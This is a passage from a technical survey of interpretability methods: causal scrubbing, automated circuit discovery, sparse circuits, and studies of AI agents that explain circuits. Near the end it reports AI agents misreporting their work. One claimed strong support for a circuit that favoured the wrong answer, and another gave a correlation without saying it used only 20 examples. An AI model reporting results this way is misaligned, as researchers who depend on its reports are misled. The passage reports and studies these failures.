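| C | Nothing | (1, 3, 8) |

Part A now runs on a first number of 4, and part B on a second number of 2. The other numbers that reach A and B come from further random inputs, since the explanation gives them no role. If the explanation is right, D should still answer yes. If A instead checks whether the first number is above 4, D will answer no, and the loss will rise.

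When one part of the model feeds several later parts, causal scrubbing runs that part separately for each route and can use a different input each time. Researchers can therefore test an explanation in which a head matters to one later head but not to another. The number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, which makes detailed explanations slow to test.

The replacements are a form of resample ablation. Redwood Research prefers this to substituting zeros or averages because the claim under test is usually that a part's output contains no relevant information about the particular input. The model may still depend on that output having its usual range of values, which a zero or an average would remove.

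The result is a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L baseline − L scrubbed) / (L baseline − L model) × 100%

L model is the loss of the intact model, L scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L baseline is the loss when the researcher destroys the information that the explanation is about. A score of 100% means that the replacements left the average loss unchanged. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it is not literally the fraction of the behaviour that the explanation covers.

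### Induction heads in a two-layer model

Redwood's researchers tested the standard account of induction on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used ordinary web text but measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to predict better than a bigram. They included these predictions whether or not induction would give the right answer, because they also wanted to explain what determines when the model uses induction.

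The model's loss on this text was 0.160. When its two induction heads ran on a different text and everything else ran on the original, the loss rose to 0.213. This increase of 0.053 measures the heads' contribution, and the scores below are percentages of it.

The standard account implies that an induction head's queries come only from the embedding of the current token, its keys only from what the previous-token head copied from one position back, and its values only from the embedding of the token it attends to. The researchers replaced every other input to the two heads with its value on the other text. The model then recovered 35% of the gap that the two heads account for, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194 (0.213 − 0.35 × 0.053).

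The researchers also scrubbed the inputs to the queries, keys and values one at a time, then revised their explanation several times. The last column gives the loss implied by the combined score.

| Version | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
| 1. Add the average effect of first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
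| 2. Use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
| 4. Describe three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |

The queries were the weakest part of the standard account. In every row, the combined score is within about a percentage point of the product of the other three scores (for example, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36), so an error in one input seems to reduce the benefit of getting the others right.

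The researchers made the first revision after noticing that first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token. This changes the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads may have learned to read the changed version. So the researchers let the induction heads use the output of all the first-layer heads at the relevant positions, but took the first-layer heads' attention patterns from the other text. The induction heads could then rely on what the earlier heads do on average, but not on how their attention varies with the context.

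In the second revision, queries and keys could depend on the current token and the two before it. An induction head could then match "and the" instead of only "the", as the red car and blue van example required. The gain from 62% to 76% suggests that the model uses longer matches, as Elhage and colleagues had hinted in their corrected diagram.

Average attention patterns describe some heads poorly. Three first-layer heads attend mostly to copies of the current token, wherever they occur, and the previous token head sometimes attends elsewhere. The third version left these four heads intact where they feed the queries and keys, and recovered 91%.

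The researchers were happy with this score but not with the explanation. The third version runs these heads intact, so it tests whether they matter but not what they compute. In this model, the values carry no information about position, so a first-layer head that attends to an earlier copy of "Democratic" produces the same output as if it had attended to the current "Democratic". The fourth version therefore computes the output of the three copy-seeking heads as if they always attended to the current token. It replaces the difference between this and their real output with the same difference computed on the other text. It also goes back to an average pattern for the previous token head. The researchers preferred this version because it allows many more replacements and lowers the score by only five percentage points.

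They also tried to describe when the previous token head behaves unusually. It does so after curly quotation marks and apostrophes, after "a" or "an", and when the current token is a full stop or "to". Treating these cases as one "atypical" category raised the combined score from 86% to 89%, although the researchers thought this rule was clearly somewhat wrong. After "a", for instance, the head attends two tokens back, and at a full stop it often attends to the full stop itself.

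### A transformer that checks parentheses

Redwood's other test used a toy model, a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model was right 99.99% of the time on the random strings in these experiments. Earlier, unpublished work had led the researchers to think that it checks two things: whether the string has as many opening parentheses as closing ones, and whether, reading from right to left, the opening parentheses never outnumber the closing ones.

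In a balanced string, opening parentheses make up exactly half of the whole string and at most half of any stretch that runs up to the last character. The model appears to check both of these proportions.

| String | Opening share of the whole | Highest opening share of any ending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1/2 | 1/2 | Balanced |
| `())` | 1/3 | 1/3 | Fails the count test |
| `())(` | 1/2 | 1 | Fails the nesting test |

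The simplest claim was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 pass the result of the count test to the output and head 2.1 passes on the result of the nesting test. The researchers replaced each head's contribution with its contribution on another string that had the same result on that head's test, and recovered 88% of the loss. But heads 1.0 and 2.0 also seemed to reject strings like `)(`, which have equal counts but start with a closing parenthesis. When the researchers added "starts with an open parenthesis" to the test for these two heads, they recovered 93%.

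They warned that a wrong feature can score nearly as well as a better one. Equal counts did so because it agrees with the fuller feature on most strings. Someone who had seen only the 88% would have had no clear reason to look for a mistake. Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that agree on every input in the dataset.

The fullest version of the explanation also specified where the three heads get their information. Head 0.0 calculates the opening share and writes it along one direction of the residual stream. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 read it at the first parenthesis, and head 2.1 checks the nesting condition at every position. Adding the claims about the inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 gave 88%, adding those about head 2.1 gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%.

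The claims about head 2.1 were especially likely to fail the test. This head rejects a string if there is a sign of imbalance at any position, and the test fills up to 40 positions with values from different strings. If the nesting feature is slightly wrong, at least one of those values will probably contain a sign of imbalance. In an early version of this test, the average loss was 3.61 on balanced strings but stayed low on unbalanced ones.

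The researchers later pointed out that the 72% version predicts worse than a constant guess. About 26% of the strings are balanced. A model that ignores the string and always gives a 26% probability of "balanced" has a loss of

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573

The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, which scored 72% because the baseline was so bad. Redwood's baseline shuffles the answers, so the model is almost certain every time but wrong 39% of the time, and its loss is 4.30. On that scale, the constant guess would score 87%. The last column below shows roughly what the scores would be if the constant guess counted as 0%.

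| Version | Loss recovered | Approximate loss | Score against a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two tests | 88% | 0.52 | 10% |
| With "starts with an open parenthesis" | 93% | 0.30 | 47% |
| Fullest version | 72% | 1.22 | −113% |

The researchers still considered the fullest explanation meaningful. The scrubbed model remains as confident as the original, so its errors are penalised heavily, and they expected it to do much better than a constant guess once its confidence was rescaled. This is reasonable, but they did not report testing it. The third feature also looks much more important under the second baseline, where adding it raises the score from about 10% to 47%, compared with 88% to 93% under the first.

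### How false explanations can score well

Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so it can miss changes that help on some inputs and hurt on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* illustrates this with a model that should add up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. A false explanation says that the model ignores the last number, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random:

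| Real last number | Replacement | Size of the model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100%. The improvement in the second row is possible only because the model was already wrong, and this kind of cancellation is more likely when a model does badly on the task.

Looking at each input separately would expose the problem, because the size of the error changes by 2 in half of the cases, an average change of 1. Researchers disagree about whether to use such a measure routinely. Some object that it penalises an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise that doesn't affect average performance. Others argue that what looks like harmless noise on one set of inputs may matter on another, and that mistakes in an explanation should not be able to pass as noise.

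An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs exactly and still be incomplete. Suppose a model computes sin x + sin x − sin x. An explanation with a single sin x always gives the right output but leaves out two of the three parts. Leaving out the negative heads of the indirect object circuit causes a similar problem.

A false explanation can even make the model look better than it is. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* describes a game in which the model has to guess a bit, 0 or 1, that it cannot work out. On easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" always earns 0. The model sensibly guesses on easy rounds and outputs "I don't know" on hard ones, averaging 0.25 points.

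Now suppose someone claims that the model gives the right answer on hard rounds. To test this, causal scrubbing replaces each hard round with another round for which the explanation predicts the same answer. Half of these replacements are easy rounds on which the model happens to guess the bit that is right for the original round, so the scrubbed model earns 10 points. Its average score rises from 0 to 5 on hard rounds and falls from 0.5 to 0.25 on easy rounds, where it now sometimes says "I don't know". Overall, it averages about 2.6 points, ten times as much as the real model. The right answers on hard rounds come from using the explanation to choose the replacements.

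A subtler version of this problem occurred in the parentheses experiments. When the researchers split the input to head 2.1 into several terms and drew each from a different string, the score rose from 77% to 84%, although a more specific explanation should normally score lower. Drawing terms separately can reduce harmful noise. Suppose a noise term with variance v is the sum of two identical halves. Each half has variance v/4, and the total is v because the halves always move together. If they are drawn from different inputs instead, the total variance is v/4 + v/4, or v/2. The researchers did not consider the higher score legitimate.

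### Specificity and what score is enough

An explanation that treats everything as relevant allows no replacements, so it always scores 100%, while one that treats nothing as relevant scores 0%. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the explanation ruled out. Of the third and fourth accounts of induction, for example, the one with the higher score rules out less.

An explanation can seem more specific than it is. If a node is labelled "this part sorts the list", causal scrubbing tests whether the part's output behaves like a sorted list, so any sorting method would pass. To test for a particular method, the researcher has to divide the node into that method's steps. Similarly, scrubbing a node labelled "previous token head" might only test whether a certain head matters.

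Redwood considered giving each explanation a budget for how much information it can treat as relevant, but did not work this out in detail. Without such a budget, comparing related explanations is more informative than looking at a single score. For the parentheses model, an explanation in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 use the output of head 0.0 scored 88%. Replacing that output with its value on a random string still gave 84%, so only the four-point difference supports the claim about head 0.0.

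There is no agreed passing score. A few months after publication, one of the method's authors wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. They were sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but did not know whether a score of 50% meant that it was mostly right or useless. They suggested using the scores to search for explanations, then judging an explanation by what it lets researchers do, such as construct inputs that fool the model. The list-counting circuit passed a test of this kind because researchers could use it to predict the effects of stray brackets and long lists.

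Another proposal is to let an opponent try to lower the score. The opponent could choose the most damaging replacements that the explanation allows. In the adding example, always using 1 as the last number raises the average error from 2 to 3, which exposes the false explanation. Or the opponent could add details to the explanation, so that a replacement has to be acceptable under both versions. For example, requiring the terms in the parentheses model to come from the same string brings the score back down from 84% to 77%. Redwood did not find a general way to combine two explanations that divide the model into incompatible parts.

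### Objections and later methods

Nanda liked the idea but worried that causal scrubbing is too strict a test of whether a circuit is real. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, replied that if a model really has the structure someone describes, the allowed replacements should not hurt its performance. This is convincing for an explanation meant to be complete. But researchers often claim only to have found the main route, which can be true even if smaller routes matter too. The 35% result for induction refutes the standard account as a full description of these heads, but it does not show that the two-head mechanism is absent.

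The method is also limited in practice because it needs other inputs with exactly the same value of a feature, and the dataset may not contain any. It treats nearly equal values as different, so it handles continuous features awkwardly. Researchers can split a part's output into a predicted value and a remainder, as Redwood did for head 0.0, but this takes extra work.

In a later review, Shlegeris said that few researchers had built on causal scrubbing. He thought this was because the method is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, and because researchers in the field put little effort into checking whether their explanations are faithful. The poor scores helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability a few months after publication. Another researcher disagreed that the method had so little influence, and reported that an explanation of modular addition had held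 up quite well under a causal scrubbing test. Later teams still came to doubt parts of this "clock" explanation, so a good score doesn't show that all the details are right.

Gao and colleagues drew heavily on causal scrubbing to test their sparse circuits, but the circuits did not fully meet its standard, so they used mean ablation, which is more lenient. They argued that an unusual average value should harm a circuit much more often than it helps, so mean ablation was unlikely to make their explanations look better than they were. They also checked that removing the parts they considered relevant destroyed performance. Redwood's appendix describes how averages could mislead in a model trained with dropout. Replacing a part's output with its average might activate a backup, as if the part were missing, and so make the part look irrelevant. A value from another input would give the model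 wrong information without activating the backup. The choice of replacement made a large difference for the docstring circuit.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, instead ask how well the model could do without any information from a part. The replacement must not depend on the input, so they use the constant that gives the lowest loss. This avoids blaming a part for damage caused by a badly chosen replacement. The method measures how much a part matters, but it does not test a claim about what the part computes.

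*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists interchange interventions and causal scrubbing as the two popular ways to check causal claims. An interchange intervention makes the same change to the model and the explanation, then checks whether their outputs still agree. In the example with three numbers, the researcher could start from (5, 1, 7) and replace part A's value with the one it has on an input whose first number is 2. According to the explanation, the answer should then change from yes to no. Causal scrubbing would never make this replacement, because it makes only changes that should leave the answer the same according to the explanation. However, it can mix more inputs in one run because it treats each route separately. Because of these differences, each method can reject explanations that the other accepts.

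*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns claims about circuits into formal statistical tests. The docstring circuit passed the minimality test, which looks for unnecessary connections, whereas two other published circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect. Passing this test doesn't show that the docstring circuit is complete, and its low scores elsewhere suggest that it is missing something.

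Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with the uncertainty in the scores themselves. Researchers often report one number from a few thousand replacements, having watched the results come in and revised the test along the way. Asiaee asks them to state which inputs and which replacements the claim covers, since testing mild changes and testing severe ones answer different questions. If each test gives a result between 0 and 1, and the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the average is within

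√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, 738 tests are enough. If the researcher checks after every test and may stop at any time, the simplest valid margin at that point is about 0.11. A more efficient method reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments. The framework also lets researchers concentrate on likely failures and reweight the results, so that the final figure still describes the original set of replacements.

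Narrower margins do not help if the score measures the wrong thing. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, therefore asks researchers to state the assumptions behind their experiments. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch does not activate a dormant circuit that does the same job. That assumption can easily fail, as GPT-2 small's backup heads show.

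## Leaving the search to algorithms and AI agents

To explain a behaviour, researchers have to find the parts of the model that produce it and work out what each part does. Heimersheim and Janiak did both by hand for the docstring circuit. Since 2023, algorithms have been able to do much of the search, although people still choose the behaviour, the prompts and the measure of success. Working out what the parts do has been harder to automate. In 2026, several teams tested whether AI agents could do it, with mixed results.

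### Deleting connections one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced an algorithm called ACDC, which copies the backward search that researchers had been doing by hand. It treats the model as a graph, with a connection wherever one part's output feeds into another part. The researcher supplies prompts, matching corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. The algorithm then runs a simple loop:

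1. Start at the output, with every connection in place.
2. Pick one connection into the current part and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the predictions are from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. If this change raised the divergence by less than τ, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
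5. After testing every connection into this part, move back to the next part.

One test of ACDC used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

ACDC never reconsiders a deletion, so its result can depend on the order in which it tests the parts. In an OR circuit, where either of two parts is enough, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other, even if the model normally relies on the first. The results also depended heavily on the corrupted prompts and the measure of success. On two small models whose circuits were known in advance, ACDC did badly with values from corrupted prompts but found the exact circuit when it used zeros instead.

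ACDC also starts from scratch for every behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a neural network to do the pruning, so that it could reuse what it had learned. A filter based on gradients first reduces GPT-2 small's connections to the 3,000 that look most important. At each step, the agent can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, cut everything that leaves one part, or stop. It earns a reward whenever a cut increases this quantity:

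w(1 − k/3000) − λ × max(0, target − f), where f = 1 − KL(circuit) / KL(no connections)

Here k is the number of connections left, and w and λ are fixed weights. The first term favours small circuits, and the second adds a heavy penalty only when f falls below a target. Khadka calls f faithfulness, but it measures only how closely the circuit's predictions match the model's.

Khadka trained the agent on four versions each of the indirect object, greater-than and docstring tasks, then froze it and tested it on seven new behaviours. Its circuits scored 0.997 on choosing a pronoun to match a name and 0.83 on a simple syllogism. They contained most of the parts that earlier researchers had identified, including 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement. The agent had therefore learned something general about pruning, but in a direct comparison ACDC found smaller circuits for nine of the ten behaviours.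 Four of these behaviours are shown below.

| Behaviour | ACDC: connections | ACDC: runs of GPT-2 | MechRL: connections | MechRL: runs of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 | 11,918 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 4,383 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Docstring | 502 | 19,940 | 725 | 2,448 |
| Pronoun (new to the agent) | 67 | 4,155 | 390 | 2,422 |

The agent needs fewer runs per behaviour than ACDC, which averaged about 8,300 across the ten behaviours, but training the agent took about 600,000. It would therefore save runs overall only after roughly 100 new behaviours. This estimate assumes that the agent works well enough on new behaviours without further training. The agent that found the pronoun circuit in the table had trained further on that behaviour, which took about 40,000 extra runs, more than ACDC used on any behaviour.

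Khadka had to leave out induction because it is spread over too many connections in GPT-2 small. The filter would have had to keep about 16,000 of them, more than the agent could handle.

### Training models to have small circuits

With a circuit of 84 connections between whole heads and MLP layers, someone still has to work out what each part computes. Gao and colleagues tried to make this easier by training the weight-sparse models that the list-counting circuit came from. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in their sparsest models. With so few connections per neuron, a model is less likely to spread one concept over many channels of the residual stream. They also added a table of bigram scores directly to the logits, so that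 the other weights wouldn't have to store common pairs of tokens.

Each of their twenty Python tasks offers a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to follow a variable with ".add" if it holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every neuron, every attention channel and every point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream its own on/off switch. Switching a part off freezes it at its average value over the training text. An optimiser then looks for the switches that minimise

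task loss + c × (number of parts switched on)

where c sets the price of each extra part. A switch jumps straight from off to on, so it has no useful gradient, and the optimiser uses the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

On average, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same loss on ordinary text. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability. Small circuits also aren't always readable, because on harder tasks a concept was often still spread over several parts that did other jobs too. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, including the list-counting one, and explained them by hand, which took about a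 day each.

### How the model closes a string

The simplest of the three circuits decides how to close a Python string. After `print("hello`, the model should predict `")`, and after `print('hello`, it should predict `')`. In both cases, the opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in three steps:

1. **Detect the quotation mark.** A neuron in the first MLP layer is active on both `("` and `('`. A second neuron is positive on `("` and negative on `('`.
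2. **Find it again.** A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to wherever the string opened.
3. **Copy the type.** The same head uses the second neuron as its value. A positive output raises the logit of `")`, and a negative one raises that of `')`.

Suppose the query is 5, and the key is 1 at the opening token and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening token gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94%, of the attention. If the value there is 1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about 0.94 or −0.94.

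Gao and colleagues checked the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. They also measured how entangled the circuit is with the rest of the model by counting connections. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of these neurons and channels respond to other things elsewhere in the training text, so the labels above are most reliable on the task itself.

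On this account, a prompt with two strings might fool the model. If `print('a')` comes before `print("b`, there are two opening tokens. If their keys were equal, they would get equal attention and their values would cancel. The model may avoid this. Gao and colleagues noticed that some key channels grow steadily through the text, which favours recent tokens. Testing prompts with two strings would show whether this head also favours recent tokens.

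### Circuits the model doesn't use

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained similar models on simple stories and pruned them on three English tasks. The main result mostly held up. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable, but some circuits did not describe what the full model was doing.

The most striking example used a nonsense version of a task in which the model continues a phrase like "when Leo ran," with "he" or "she". The researcher changed the correct answers to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

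Pruning can create a behaviour like this because it chooses what to remove. Suppose four parts of a model affect the choice between "is" and "when", with these invented contributions to the logit difference:

| Part | After a man's name | After a woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −3 |
| B | −3 | +3 |
| C | +2 | −2 |
| D | −2 | +2 |
| Full model | 0 | 0 |
| Only A and C | +5 | −5 |

The full model has no preference, but deleting B and D leaves a circuit that does the nonsense task perfectly. Replacing B and D with their averages has the same effect as deleting them, because each averages zero over the two kinds of name.

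Parts also changed roles after pruning. One node in a question-mark circuit separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but not in the original. In a pronoun circuit, the original head attended strongly to the name, but the pruned head attended equally to every token, so someone studying only the pruned circuit would miss the original head's attention to the name. The pruned circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that were nearly inactive on everything except names.

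A simple check that the full model can do the task would catch the nonsense circuit. It would not catch the next problem, which concerns a task the model really does. In a simplified version of the indirect object task, the model completes "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", to match the first name. The researcher pruned using only prompts with one man and one woman. At least two rules work on those prompts:

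| First name, second name | Right answer | Match the first name | Choose the opposite gender to the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia, Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo, Samuel | him | him | her |
| Mia, Rita | her | her | him |

The original model was right 89% of the time on prompts like the first two and 81% on prompts like the last two, so it can't be relying only on the second rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these produced a circuit that assigned almost no probability to the right answer when both names had the same gender.

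*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls part of this problem "circuit non-uniqueness", meaning that two different circuits both come within a set tolerance of the full model's accuracy. Here, as with the docstring task, telling the circuits apart required a new kind of prompt.

The researcher cautioned that these results show a flaw in the pruning method but give little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. The replication also replaced pruned parts with zeros, because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. In hindsight, the researcher thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. The 100 runs also shared settings tuned in advance, so they may be less independent than they look.

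Some proposed remedies change the pruning itself. One holds layer normalisation at its original scale, because pruning otherwise shrinks the divisor, as ablation can, and makes a few weak contributions look like a strong one. Fixing the scale led to much larger circuits. These handled same-gender prompts better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so the change is at best a partial remedy.

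Another researcher suggested removing a random selection of the parts outside the circuit on each run, instead of all of them. In the nonsense example, B would sometimes remain and cancel A, so the false circuit would stop working. An opponent could also choose the most damaging selection, as long as it used the same one for a whole batch of prompts. If it could choose a new selection for each prompt, it could exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit. The replication's author would first settle on a good measure of faithfulness, then redesign the pruning to satisfy it and check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

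### One weight at a time

Researchers can also avoid choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description can capture when a single weight matters across all of a model's training text. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave these to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

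To score a guess, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the function predicted it mattered, then removed it only where the function predicted it mattered. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the function applies leaves an increase of 0.0002, those positions recover 80% of the effect. If keeping it only at the other positions leaves an increase of 0.0009, they recover 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.80 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.80. A weight passed if its best function scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all tokens. The second condition prevents a function from scoring well by covering nearly every token.

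The table shows how many nonzero weights passed on text the language model had not seen. The stricter test used ten separate samples and required a weight's average score to pass reliably.

| Model | New text | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (from Gao and colleagues) | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17% | 10% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 5% | 0.4% |

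This supports the idea that sparse training itself makes a model easier to interpret, because the comparison doesn't depend on the pruning method. But even by the looser test, most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models are still unexplained. Using a different language model could also change the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but it didn't change the order of the four models. The functions also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

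Whether a weight seems interpretable can depend on the form of the description. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. When the functions could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When they could look back up to eight tokens, the best score was 0.83. If the search had been limited to the current token, this weight would have been wrongly classed as uninterpretable.

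### Agents that already know the answer

AI agents can also try to explain circuits in ordinary models. An agent here is a language model that can run experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. The obvious test is to give the agent a circuit that people have already explained and compare its explanation with theirs.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuits. The agent could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and write its own prompts. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones, but it did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked to interpret them in one go.

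The agreement was also hard to interpret. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without running any experiments, it listed the heads by number and described what each type does. This knowledge would have been easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, seldom used the original terms, and gave explanations that didn't perfectly match the original ones.

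To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. If the agent were only reciting from memory, this should have made little difference to its accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so the agent was using the evidence. Below that level accuracy hardly fell, which could mean either that the agent filled the gaps from memory or that the real pattern was still detectable.

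The published explanations aren't a perfect standard either. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but on 150 passages of ordinary text it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent could reasonably have declined to use that label, and it would have lost marks for doing so.

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their QK circuits, or their OV circuits, should hardly change the model's predictions. So if an agent has grouped the heads well, swaps within a group should change the predictions less than swaps between groups. Groups made by experts scored much better than random ones, and the agent's groups usually scored in between. The check tests which heads belong together, but not whether the agent has described them correctly.

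### Testing agents on circuits with known answers

Another solution is to use models that nobody has written about and whose circuits are known by construction. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so each step of the program has a known place in the model. Because compiled weights look nothing like trained ones, a later collection, InterpBench, retrains the models until their weights look more natural, while keeping each step in the same part of the model.

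Khan, Kohli and colleagues built a benchmark from 84 of these circuits, with 163 parts to explain, in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). In one circuit, the model outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks.

Their agent, HYVE, is told which parts form the circuit and sees a few inputs and outputs. It then takes one part at a time through a loop:

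1. **Observe.** Write and run code to examine the part's activations or attention patterns.
2. **Hypothesise.** State in a sentence or two what the part does.
3. **Validate.** Plan an intervention that could prove this wrong, write the code, run it and decide whether the result supports the hypothesis. If not, return to step 2.

The loop stops after three hypotheses. At the end, HYVE assigns each part one of five roles, such as "indicator" for the layer that marks each "x", and describes the task as a whole. Khan and colleagues tried HYVE with four language models. The last column shows how humans rated the validation plans for 17 of the parts.

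| Language model | Roles correct | Tasks correct | Code that ran | Validation plans (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The role scores look less impressive given that 72 of the 163 parts have the role "mapper", so an agent that always answered "mapper" would be right 44% of the time. Written descriptions are a harder test, and the best model scored only 0.59 out of 1 on them. Newer models have replaced these four, so the figures probably understate what an agent can do now.

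Validation was the weak step. The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but their experiments often failed to test those hypotheses. In one case, the agent claimed that a layer combined information from earlier tokens to detect spam. It planned to change the layer's output at the spam words and see whether performance fell. A fall would show that the layer matters, but not that it combines information. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but almost half of its code crashed, often because arrays had the wrong shape. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code but weaker plans.

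An agent can also get the right answer without properly testing it. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation step, Claude's score on roles fell only from 79% to 73%, and GPT-5.4's from 74% to 70%. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. It described the tasks as accurately as HYVE did but intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A high score for describing tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood a circuit.

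Weak validation matters more in models trained on real text, where many parts seem relevant but have no effect. Khan and colleagues tried HYVE on ten parts of Llama-3-8B that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. Some carry signs of the answer but make little difference when removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight parts correctly and got the other two partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best task score on the benchmark, got seven of the ten wrong, usually because it mistook a sign of the answer for a cause of it.

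### Checking whole projects

Agents can also run an entire study, from the plan to the final report. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of mechanistic interpretability research. Agents had produced 20 of them, half by repeating published studies and half by pursuing open questions. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers. The team's evaluation agent, MechEvalAgent, read each report, reran the code and worked through a checklist.

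Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a problem with coherence, such as a conclusion that the results did not support. The first figure is less serious than it sounds, because a project counted even if it failed only one checklist item in one of three evaluations. Many of the failures were missing packages or errors that the original agent had fixed a few steps later. The human repositories had similar problems, including missing code for published experiments.

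Other failures changed the conclusion. One agent tried to reproduce the indirect object circuit and reported a result that "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, meaning that it slightly favoured the wrong name on average. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published result and wrote the conclusion it expected. In a study of acronyms, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the model without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation for the full set was higher, at 0.72.

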